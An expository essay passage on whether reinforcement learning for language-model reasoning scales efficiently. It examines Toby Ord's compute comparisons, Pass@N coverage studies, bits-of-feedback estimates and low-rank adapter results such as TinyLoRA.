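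The 9x includes the effect of longer answers. For the Claude models, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain, in orders of magnitude, to training and half to longer thinking, which also gives a rough value of r for longer reasoning. If the total gain was 10x, longer thinking contributed √10, or about 3x, and used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. An OOM of pretraining would then be worth 2 to 2.6 OOMs of reasoning, and Ord's million would be too low. But if the total gain was 100x, the top of their range, r would be only 1 to 1.3. This is the only estimate that compares pretraining with longer reasoning directly, and it is too uncertain to show whether the million is too high or too low.

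A 9x gain from so little extra training is still compatible with a shallow slope, because the slope also depends on how many times RL compute multiplied to produce that gain. If GPT-4o had no reasoning RL, that number is undefined, since no multiple of zero is positive. Some of the gain may also have come from a one-off step, since o1's reasoning training included learning from written examples of reasoning as well as RL.

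Suppose that RL starts at 0.001% of pretraining compute and that Ord's exponent of 3 is correct, so that every 1,000x increase in RL is worth a 10x increase in pretraining. The first 1,000x increase takes RL to 1% of pretraining compute, so the developer gets the equivalent of ten times the pretraining for about 1% more training compute. The second takes RL to ten times pretraining compute. Total training compute rises about elevenfold for another gain of the same size, which is about the increase that scaling up pretraining would have required. The third would take RL to 10,000 times pretraining compute, so although the slope is the same throughout, only the first increase adds little to total training compute.

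## How much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer reasoning

The first reasoning models improved because of both RL and much longer answers, and Ord argues that the extra length produced most of the improvement. He says RL makes a model slightly better at a given number of tokens and also teaches it to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which raises its scores far more.

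For evidence, Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he takes to be the model Anthropic started from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished chat model, so it is a "base model" only in the sense that it came before the reasoning training. Using scores from Ho and Berg's study for Epoch AI, Ord plots accuracy against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis and draws a trend line through the reasoning model's results at different lengths. The base model lies slightly below this line. The vertical gap is the gain from training when answers are the same length, and the rise along the line to the longest answers is the gain from using more tokens.

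| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg had attributed about half of the gain to training, whose contribution they measured with thinking switched off. People who stress training often make a similar comparison, pointing out that reasoning models beat their base models in mathematics and science even without thinking. But Ho and Berg noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor with thinking off. On MATH, Ord's line rises 28 points over a factor of 30, or about 19 points per order of magnitude, so doubling the length adds nearly 6 points. Longer answers would therefore account for about half of the 12-point gain that his line implies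 with thinking off. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the units, since Ho and Berg measured gains in orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and Ord uses percentage points.

The 92% figure for the mock AIME is probably too high, because the base model scores close to 0% there and a straight trend line fits that part of an S-shaped curve poorly. Ord found that the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning whichever S-curve he fitted. His guess about the base model matters less, because if Anthropic had improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet in other ways before the reasoning training, those improvements would account for some of the gain at equal length, and RL's own contribution would be even smaller.

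All three rows describe one pair of models and the first round of reasoning training. Ord wants to know how another tenfold increase in RL would change the trend line, but outsiders can compare only released models. Those models also differ in other ways, which would make the gain at equal length look larger than the gain from RL alone.

He did try to work out the split for future growth from the slopes on OpenAI's charts. In the discussion of his essay, he suggested that a developer should add two orders of magnitude of inference for each one of RL. RL has half the slope of inference, so with half the orders of magnitude as well, it would supply a fifth of the total gain. But that allocation doesn't follow from the slopes alone. If the gain is a·log R + 2a·log I, where R is spending on RL and I is spending on inference, the best way to divide a fixed budget satisfies a/R = 2a/I, so I = 2R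 at every scale. Both budgets then grow by the same factor, and RL supplies a third of the gain.

### Where extra inference stops helping

One commenter on Ord's essay thought he had missed the main reason for doing RL, which is to raise the plateau that a model reaches with more inference. GPT-5 with an enormous inference budget is far better than GPT-4 with one, so its plateau is higher. A developer gains little by training a model to do what it could already do with more tokens. RL is worthwhile because it lets a model do tasks that the earlier model would fail however long it reasoned.

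The commenter proposed testing Ord's ratio on Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI that had probably received at least 10,000 times as much RL as some earlier version of itself. If the ratio holds, that earlier version should perform as well as Grok 4 when given 100 times the inference compute, for instance by reasoning 10 times longer in each of 10 parallel attempts. The commenter evidently did not expect this to work, but admitted that it was unclear how far RL raises the plateau. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 does not settle that, because OpenAI changed much more between them than the amount of RL.

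Ord replied that he agreed about longer reasoning and had said so in the essay. RL lets a model use chains of thought that would have been useless to it before, and he regards this as RL's main benefit. But he argued that the developer then has to pay for those chains of thought. He was arguing against people who expected token use to rise only once, after which RL would bring further gains without raising the cost per answer.

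This left Ord and the commenter fairly close. The commenter had understood Ord to be predicting that progress would slow within a few years, and found it much less controversial that RL would keep making harder tasks possible through longer reasoning. Ord conceded that one sentence of his conclusion was stronger than he had intended. He had written that developers "may have lost the ability" to turn more compute into more intelligence; the wording in the November paper is "may be losing". He does expect a slowdown, but his main claim is that growth in compute will contribute less to progress. The commenter still expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to help at least as much as the last three, because they would make even longer reasoning worthwhile. They also disagreed about whether users would pay for longer reasoning, which depends partly on how fast the cost of a given task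 falls.

Epoch AI partly agrees with both positions. It argues that RL makes new tasks possible largely by lengthening outputs, which include tool calls and written work as well as chains of thought. Harder tasks often need more steps, and more RL does not seem to let a model do more steps in a single forward pass.

Some of the growth in tokens therefore reflects larger tasks. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, it is using the same number of tokens per unit of work. Comparing models on tasks of different lengths would count those extra tokens as longer reasoning. Ord's Claude comparison avoids this problem because both models answer the same questions.

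### Why the gain has no unique split

Suppose that we measure capability as a time horizon, in minutes of human working time, and that RL doubles this horizon and longer reasoning triples it.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| After RL | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

The total gain is 50 minutes. If the developer adds RL first, RL raises capability from 10 to 20 minutes and longer reasoning raises it from 20 to 60, so RL accounts for 10 of the 50 minutes, or 20%. If longer reasoning comes first, it raises capability from 10 to 30 minutes and RL raises it from 30 to 60, so RL accounts for 30 minutes, or 60%. The models and the final result are the same in both cases.

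On a logarithmic scale, RL accounts for the same share of the gain whether it is counted before or after longer reasoning. It contributes a factor of 2 out of a total factor of 6, so its share is log 2 / log 6, or 39%. This works only because longer reasoning triples capability both before and after RL. Ord and the commenter agree that real models behave differently, since RL is what makes long reasoning useful.

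If the untrained model with long reasoning reaches only 12 minutes instead of 30, longer reasoning multiplies capability by 1.2 before RL and by 3 after it. RL's share of the gain on the logarithmic scale is still 39% if RL is added first, but log 5 / log 6, or 90%, if it is added second. Averaging the two shares would be a convention for dividing credit and would not show how much either ingredient does alone.

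Ord attributes 82% of the gain on MATH to longer reasoning, but that share depends on counting the effect of training first. To calculate it in the other order, he would need the base model's score with 30 times as many tokens, and his chart has only one point for that model. If the extra tokens had raised its score by 2 points, training would account for the other 32 of the 34 points, or 94%. His figures do answer the narrower question of how much of the improvement a user would keep if the reasoning model had to answer as briefly as its predecessor. On MATH, that is 6 of the 34 points.

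### Giving the base model more attempts

The missing measurement is hard to make directly, because a base model usually cannot put 30 times as many tokens to good use in one attempt. Researchers can instead let it try each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts, also called its coverage. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success is

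1 − (1 − p)^N

and Pass@N is the average of this over the benchmark. At N = 1,024, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts already counts for 64% of a solved problem.

Yue and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that RL-trained models outperform their base models when N is small, but the base models overtake them when N is large. This suggested that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, while losing some others. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues found instead that prolonged RL can broaden coverage.

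Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one set of experiments, reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained another version of Qwen with 5,000 coding problems added. RL most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics.

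Pass@1 and Pass@1024 can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. For example, if a benchmark has two problems and the base model solves one in 40% of its attempts and the other in 1%, its Pass@1 is 20.5% and its Pass@1024 is almost 100%. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% while Pass@1024 falls to 50%.

Cheng and colleagues tested the models on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solves. After training on mathematics, with no planning problems, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt (Pass@1) and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024). Gemma's Pass@1024 also rose, but its Pass@1 fell.

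| | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before RL, BoxNet | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen after RL, BoxNet | 9.9% | 51.0% |

On BoxNet, the base model solves 34% of the problems with 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solves 9.9% with one, so extra inference can substitute for RL when the trained model gets only one attempt. The base model needs at least three attempts to match that 9.9%, because N attempts can solve at most N times as many problems as one. But the trained model solves 51% with 1,024 attempts, so RL raised the share of BoxNet problems that repeated sampling can solve at this budget, as the commenter had argued. RL lowered that share on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

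Whether coverage rose or fell also varied with the training data and the model. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, training Qwen on mathematics alone changed its coverage in the opposite direction from training that included coding problems. On the 2025 AIME, the same mathematics training changed Qwen's and Gemma's coverage in opposite directions. *ProRL* had found its large gains mostly where the base model's coverage was low, and BoxNet fits that pattern.

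Pass@1024 is nevertheless a generous way to score a base model, because it counts a problem as solved if just one of 1,024 attempts is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. For code with good tests, or for formal proofs, a program can find the correct attempt. Without such a check, the user has no way to choose among the 1,024 answers, and a majority vote will not select an answer that appears only once.

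Lucky guesses are another problem. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model that guesses widely can therefore gain coverage without solving anything, while a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer cannot. Wen and colleagues (2026), cited by Cheng and colleagues, showed that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change how base and trained models compare.

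These experiments also used a modest amount of RL. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. That comes to about 1.6 million attempts, less than a third of the number in DeepSeek-R1's main RL run. Their results are good evidence that RL can narrow coverage as well as broaden it, but they do not show which effect is larger in the much longer runs of leading developers.

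### Broader coverage without new strategies

Qwen's results on BoxNet may not mean that RL taught it a new way to plan. To see what had changed, Cheng and colleagues gave 240 questions to Qwen before and after mathematics training, and each version attempted every question 16 times. The researchers used a language model to describe the strategy behind each solution, then grouped the solutions by strategy.

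After RL, the average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest falls in coding. On one coding question, the base model used three strategies in its 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search in all 16.

But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's attempts at the same question. On another coding question, about finding patterns that occur near each other, the base model compared pairs of occurrences directly every time, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 attempts. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked this strategy. If a model uses a strategy 2% of the time, it has a 72% chance of not using it in 16 attempts.

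Cheng and colleagues' theory gives a way for coverage to grow even when every strategy was there from the start. They treat an attempt as two stages, the choice of a strategy and then its execution. In the idealised limit, RL removes the strategies that training supports less and leaves the others in their original proportions. The probability of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

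P(supported and works) / P(supported)

where both probabilities come from the base model.

Suppose the base model uses strategy X in 99.98% of its attempts and Y and Z in 0.01% each, and only Z works on a new problem. The base model then has about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If training reinforces Y and Z equally but not X, the trained model uses each of them half the time and solves the problem within a few attempts. If training reinforces only X, the trained model never uses Z and so never solves the problem. Pass@1024 on this problem rises in the first case and falls in the second, even though the model learns no new strategy in either.

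The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can show that a rise like the one on BoxNet is possible without new strategies, but not that RL invented none. For comparing compute, the difference between inventing a strategy and making an existing one more likely to succeed matters less than it might seem. A strategy that succeeds once in a million attempts is in some sense within the base model's abilities, but a user would need a million attempts on average to see it work. If RL raises the success rate to one in ten, it cuts the inference needed for that problem by a factor of 100,000.

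### From short problems to long agentic tasks

Most of the results above concern problems that a model answers in one response. In an agentic task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, the model takes many actions and observes the result of each. The arithmetic of repeated sampling changes when a task has many steps that all have to succeed. The table assumes that each step succeeds independently and that the model cannot repair a mistake.

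| Steps | Success per step | Success in 1 attempt | At least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | 95% | 7 in a trillion | 7 in a billion |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% | 99.9% |

A model that is 95% reliable per step can still complete a 100-step task if it gets many attempts and a program can recognise a success. At 500 steps it has no realistic chance, while a model that is 99% reliable per step usually succeeds at least once. If RL raised reliability from 95% to 99%, Pass@1024 would therefore barely change on the shorter task but rise enormously on the longer one. A base model that overtakes its RL-trained successor on the AIME could still have almost no chance on long tasks, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view that RL has made many of METR's tasks achievable for the first time.

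Real agents can often notice and repair errors, so their success falls more slowly with length than in the table. RL can train this ability, but Pass@N measures it poorly because each attempt starts from scratch. A longer attempt can build on earlier work and avoid an approach that has already failed. A base model's low coverage is therefore weak evidence about what it could do with the same compute in one continuous attempt.

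Repeated attempts may also be impossible outside a test environment. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a customer's data cannot start again from the same state. For such work, the success rate of a single attempt (Pass@1) matters most, and raising it is valuable even if the base model could have succeeded at least once in 1,024 tries. Where a team can copy the environment and check the results automatically, as in much of programming, Pass@N is still a useful measure of what extra inference can do.

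METR's results come closer to these tasks, though they do not isolate RL either. Ord had expected a model with more RL to handle longer tasks than its predecessor at every cost. When he plotted cost against time horizon, o1-preview lay below OpenAI's other reasoning models, but the other models' curves crossed, so each was cheaper for some task lengths. Another analyst replied that the curves show how well an agent would have done if METR had stopped it early. An agent that leaves essential work until near the end, as GPT-5 tends to, looks worse at small budgets than it would if it had known the budget in advance.

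## How many bits of feedback a training episode provides

Ord's other argument starts from the feedback that goes into training, whereas the comparisons so far infer what RL compute achieved from a model's scores. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts how much a model can learn per token it processes by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

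The unit of the estimate is the bit, which measures surprise. Learning that an event of probability p has happened provides

−log₂ p bits

A fair coin landing heads provides 1 bit of information, an event with a one-in-eight chance provides 3, and an event that was certain provides none. The expected information, called the entropy, is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads provides 0.15 bits and tails 3.3, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits.

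### Three bits per token against one bit per attempt

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. An untrained model gives them all the same probability, so seeing the actual next token provides about 16 bits of information. Once the model has learned which tokens are common, this falls to about 11 bits. A model that also uses the preceding text can predict most tokens fairly well, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

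In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to write a whole attempt before it gets any feedback. The reward provides 1 bit of information if success and failure are equally likely, and less otherwise. For reasoning models of o1's generation, Ord assumes attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, since the first DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on an AIME problem and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. For agentic tasks, he assumes a million tokens per attempt.

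| Training | Tokens per verdict | Most bits per token | Pretraining's 3 bits as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000x |
| RL on long agentic tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000x |

The figure of one million tokens is a guess based on an evaluation. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read, and Ord guessed how many of those were output. Developers do not usually publish the length of their training episodes.

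Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, because a model may fail to absorb the information it receives. To check the pretraining figure, he estimates that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, stored in 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token, which matches his estimate of the surprise per token.

The match is less reassuring than it looks because a parameter can't store as much knowledge as the computer memory it takes up. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining's lead would shrink but still be 2,000x for reasoning problems and 200,000x for agentic tasks, even if RL wasted none of its single bit.

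Ord points out that if pretraining taught less per token than the ceiling for agentic RL, GPT-4 would have learned less than one bit per million tokens. That would total less than 10 million bits, roughly the plain text of two novels, and GPT-4 can recall far more than that. His argument is therefore strong evidence that pretraining teaches more per token, but the size of the gap is uncertain by at least one order of magnitude. He also allows that partial credit could raise RL's ceiling and that some bits are worth more than others.

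### One verdict, billions of changed parameters

An update to billions of parameters can contain just one bit of information about the reward. Each attempt's update is a direction multiplied by an advantage, and Thinking Machines points out that only the advantage depends on the reward. The direction would be the same whichever answer was correct, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. If the advantage can take B distinct values, the update provides at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is. This limit applies to policy-gradient methods, and Schulman and colleagues note that other kinds of RL could learn more from an episode.

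For a question with only one correct answer, a group of attempts provides less than one bit per attempt. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 attempts at an equation gave the correct answer, 2. If the other 12 all gave 0, the rewards can show only that 2 is correct, that 0 is correct or that neither is. Three possibilities provide at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for the whole group, which is about a tenth of a bit per attempt. In general, a group with M different answers provides at most log₂(M + 1) bits. This tighter limit does not apply to programming problems, where many different programs can pass the tests.

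### How the pass rate changes the count

Ord varies the length of an attempt and mostly keeps the verdict at its maximum of 1 bit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added the other half of the calculation:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A sample is one token in pretraining and one attempt in RL. Longer attempts reduce the first factor. The second factor depends on the pass rate p. If someone reveals the right answer, Patel counts −log₂ p bits. If the model learns only whether it passed, he counts the entropy of the verdict:

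−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to four pass rates. Its last column gives the share of 16-attempt groups in which every attempt gets the same verdict.

| Pass rate | Bits from a revealed answer | Bits from pass or fail | Ratio | Groups with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 | 19% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 | 85% |
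| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 | 99.98% |

The last row describes an untrained model guessing one token out of 100,000. Patel's example is completing the sentence "The sky is". In pretraining, the model is given the next word, "blue". In RL, it guesses a word at random, and a wrong guess rules out only that word. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of trying "blue" at least once.

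Long attempts provide little information per token, and a low pass rate reduces it further. At a pass rate of 1%, attempts of 10,000 tokens provide 0.000008 bits per token on average, which raises Ord's ratio from 30,000 to about 370,000. A failure at this pass rate provides only 0.014 bits and a success 6.6, so the amount of information in a batch of attempts depends heavily on whether it includes a success.

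The advantage of a revealed answer depends on somebody already having it. If the developer has to find worked solutions by sampling from the model and keeping those that pass, each attempt yields no more information about which solutions work than it would in RL. For a task the model passes 0.001% of the time, an expert's solution saves about 100,000 attempts, but the developer needs an expert who can write one.

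Patel also argues that RL spends most of its time at pass rates where it learns very little. He assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of compute. Going from 0.001% to 10% would then take four stages of equal compute, and only a small part of training would be in the range where a verdict provides a substantial fraction of a bit.

That assumption is doubtful. Pretraining's scaling laws describe prediction loss, and a fall in loss does not imply any particular rise in the pass rate on whole problems. On the log-odds scale, a rise in pass rate from 10% to 50% is as large as a rise from 50% to 90%, which makes the informative middle range much wider.

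Language model RL also starts from a base model that can already solve some problems. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of its AIME attempts. If it had that pass rate on every problem, each verdict would provide 0.62 bits. But a model that always solved 15.6% of the problems and never solved the rest would have the same score, and its verdicts would provide no bits. The number of bits a developer gets therefore depends on finding problems that the model sometimes solves, and on replacing them as it improves.

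### When a whole group fails

At a pass rate of 1%, all 16 attempts in one of DeepSeek's groups fail with probability 0.99^16, or about 85%, and the group produces no update. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, calls such groups "silent" and gives their probability for G attempts as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where the first term covers the case in which every attempt succeeds.

Discarding these groups wastes a lot of compute but little information. At a pass rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail in about 85% of groups. The verdicts on 16 attempts provide 1.3 bits on average, and the groups in which every attempt fails account for only 0.2 of those bits. A method that could learn from those groups would therefore recover about 15% of the information in the verdicts.

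Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one success. That attempt gets an advantage of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, whereas every advantage in an evenly split group is +1 or −1. *ThinkPrior* shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in both cases, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a group with one success as much weight as an evenly split group.

In one set of experiments with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured* (2026) counted how often each problem produced a usable update. Easy problems did so on an average of 5.26 training steps per run, compared with 2.14 for problems on which the model improved slowly. The formula predicts this pattern. But 35 of the 156 problems in the analysis had at least as many usable steps as the average learnable problem, and the model still improved slowly on them, so a shortage of mixed groups explains only part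 of the slow improvement.

Earlier training can also remove the variation between samples that RL learns from. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model on worked examples of diagnosing failures in AI training runs, then applied 60 steps of RL. RL added 0.22 percentage points on similar problems, which was within the margin of error, and 0.33 points on less familiar ones. Most of the mistakes left after the first stage were identical across samples. Sagtani and Garg think this probably reduced the signal within each group of samples, even though their grader gave partial credit.

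### Above a pass rate of 50%

A revealed answer provides at least as much information as a verdict, because the model can compare the answer with its own guess. If the guess was wrong, the model also learns the correct answer. Patel therefore cannot be right that RL learns more per sample at pass rates above 50%. He drew that conclusion from his two formulas, which cross at 50% and, at a pass rate of 90%, give 0.15 bits for a revealed answer and 0.47 bits for a verdict.

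The crossing comes from comparing two different quantities. The formula −log₂ p gives the surprise when the answer with probability p turns out to be correct, while the entropy formula averages the surprise over success and failure. A fair comparison would use an average for both.

Suppose a model assigns accurate probabilities to three possible answers, 70% to A, 20% to B and 10% to C, and guesses A.

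| Feedback | If A is correct | If B is correct | If C is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer revealed | 0.51 bits | 2.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Pass or fail | 0.51 bits | 1.74 bits | 1.74 bits | 0.88 bits |

The revealed answer provides 1.16 bits on average, more than the 0.88 for RL in the second row. Patel's method ranks RL higher because it compares that 0.88 with the 0.51 in the first row. Both kinds of feedback provide the same amount of information when A is correct, but the revealed answer provides more when A is wrong, because it distinguishes B from C. With only two possible answers, they would always provide the same amount.

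The correction also affects the lower half of the range. The ratio of 82 at a pass rate of 1% holds if the model is choosing among 100 equally likely answers. If there were only two possible answers, one with a 99% chance of being correct and the other with a 1% chance, guessing the unlikely one would also give a pass rate of 1%, but revealing the answer would provide no more information than the verdict. Patel's main point still holds for open-ended problems, where a failed guess leaves many possible answers. RL's verdicts become more informative as the pass rate approaches 50%, but they never provide more information than the answer would.

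### How few parameters RL needs to change

If RL provides so little information, a model should need very little extra storage to absorb it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can be used to test this. It freezes the original model and trains only two thin matrices for each weight matrix, whose product is added to that weight matrix. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

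Thinking Machines compared adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. In supervised training on instruction and reasoning datasets, low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. In RL on two sets of mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with a Qwen3 model, learning curves were also almost identical across adapter sizes.

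Schulman and colleagues had expected this result from their bit count. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At 1 bit per attempt, these provided at most about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. DeepSeek's run of 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that run too.

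Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the dominant directions in each frozen weight matrix and trains a few numbers that control how to recombine them. Fixed random matrices convert these numbers into changes to the model. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the method can train as few as one in total. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with both RL and supervised fine-tuning.

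| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. To reach the same performance, supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the model has to store under each method. A worked solution mixes the steps that matter with incidental choices of wording, and nothing in the text marks which is which, so supervised training makes the model learn both. In RL, the features that lead to correct answers correlate with reward across many attempts, while the effects of incidental features tend to cancel out.

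The result also shows that the ceiling of one bit per attempt can be far above the amount a model learns. The RL run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 attempts and at most 90,000 bits. The adapter's 13 parameters could hold only 208 bits, yet accuracy rose by 15 points. The model was therefore not limited by a shortage of bits to fill those parameters.

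The 15-point rise depends on the test setup. In the same paper's results on harder mathematics, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and training 13 parameters raises that to 91.8%. Results on harder benchmarks are also more mixed. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "About 200" means 196 parameters in the two larger models and 252 in the smallest.

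| Model | Untrained | About 200 parameters | All parameters | Share of the full gain from about 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% | 48.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% | 59.5% | 29% |

Full training improved the mathematics model the most, by 22 points, but the tiny adapter recovered the smallest share of the gain on that model. On the 2024 AIME, training 196 parameters raised the model's score from 13% to 20%, while full training raised it to 40%. The adapter recovered 80% of the average gain when it had 100,352 parameters, which is far more than 13 but still a minute fraction of the model.

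Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All their tests were in mathematics. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which reran TinyLoRA with the same kind of RL, notes that the original paper does not specify how to draw the random matrices or whether layers share them.

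### What a small update leaves open

We can't infer how much information RL provided from the fact that a small adapter was sufficient. The rank-1 adapter in Thinking Machines' experiment had almost ten parameters for each bit RL was estimated to provide, so it would probably have been sufficient even if the estimate had been several times too low.

In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, Gernitis tested the link between feedback and adapter size more directly by giving a small Qwen model a reward for each attempt, each reasoning step or each token. If more feedback required a larger adapter, the more frequent rewards should have needed a higher rank, but rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three cases. This doesn't justify Gernitis's conclusion that the capacity hypothesis is false, because each run had only 1,600 attempts and may not have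 filled even the smallest adapter. Still, the experiment shows that a rank-1 adapter can be enough when feedback is plentiful, so the success of rank-1 adapters in ordinary RL is only weak evidence that feedback there is scarce.

Small adapters can also do well for reasons unrelated to information. *Structure Over Scale* reports that raising the rank past a threshold can make training collapse in RL but not in supervised training. A larger adapter could then lose to a smaller one because it is less stable, and the comparison would be weak evidence of how much information either had to store.

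Some of the gap between RL and supervised training that Morris and colleagues attribute to RL may come from training on text that the model was already likely to write. In their TinyLoRA experiments, as they acknowledge, the supervised model learned from solutions it had not written. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that RL left most parameters effectively unchanged, and in some cases altered only 5% of them. Supervised training also left most parameters effectively unchanged when it used outputs selected by rejection sampling, which generates many attempts and keeps the good ones.

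Whether an update counts as small also depends on the measure. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL leaves over 70% of weights unchanged, but that the changes within each layer are nearly full-rank, meaning they span almost as many independent directions as the layer allows. A rank-1 adapter could not copy these changes from full fine-tuning, even though it can reach the same accuracy.

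Some researchers conclude from the small size of RL's updates that it teaches no new abilities. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used adapters with less than 0.5% of the base model's parameters to match the accuracy of RL-trained models, and argues that the base model already had the necessary reasoning patterns. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge and RL changes only its style, for example by making answers longer.

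Both explanations are plausible for school mathematics, but the size of an update doesn't prove either one. Changing the one number that sets how many moves ahead a chess program searches can turn a weak player into a strong one that wins games it would have lost. The change is tiny because the program already contains the rules and the search procedure. Similarly, the 26 bytes of a TinyLoRA adapter are useful only with a model of 7.6 billion parameters.

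A small update can still take a lot of compute to find. Training the 13 numbers took 90,000 attempts, each of which the model had to write in full. By Thinking Machines' calculation, a training pass with LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds as much compute as one with full fine-tuning, even when the update is thousands of times smaller.

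## Whether fewer bits mean less capability per order of magnitude

RL raised the AIME accuracy of DeepSeek's model about fivefold, even though it provided far fewer bits of feedback than pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 44 trillion bits at Ord's 3 bits per token. The verdicts in the RL run provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about one for every eight million from pretraining. Predicting how much a model will improve therefore requires considering what the bits are about as well as how many there are.

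### Bits about the task and bits about everything else

In July 2026, a machine learning researcher who had at first agreed with Ord offered the explanation that RL provides far fewer bits than next-token prediction, but they all concern the task. An RL reward depends on whether the model completed the task, which is what the developer cares about. Next-token prediction spreads its feedback over every token, and most tokens have little to do with success, like the incidental wording that Morris and colleagues described in worked solutions. Most of the update is therefore noise for the purpose of completing the task. Ord allows for something similar in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where his example of low-value information is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

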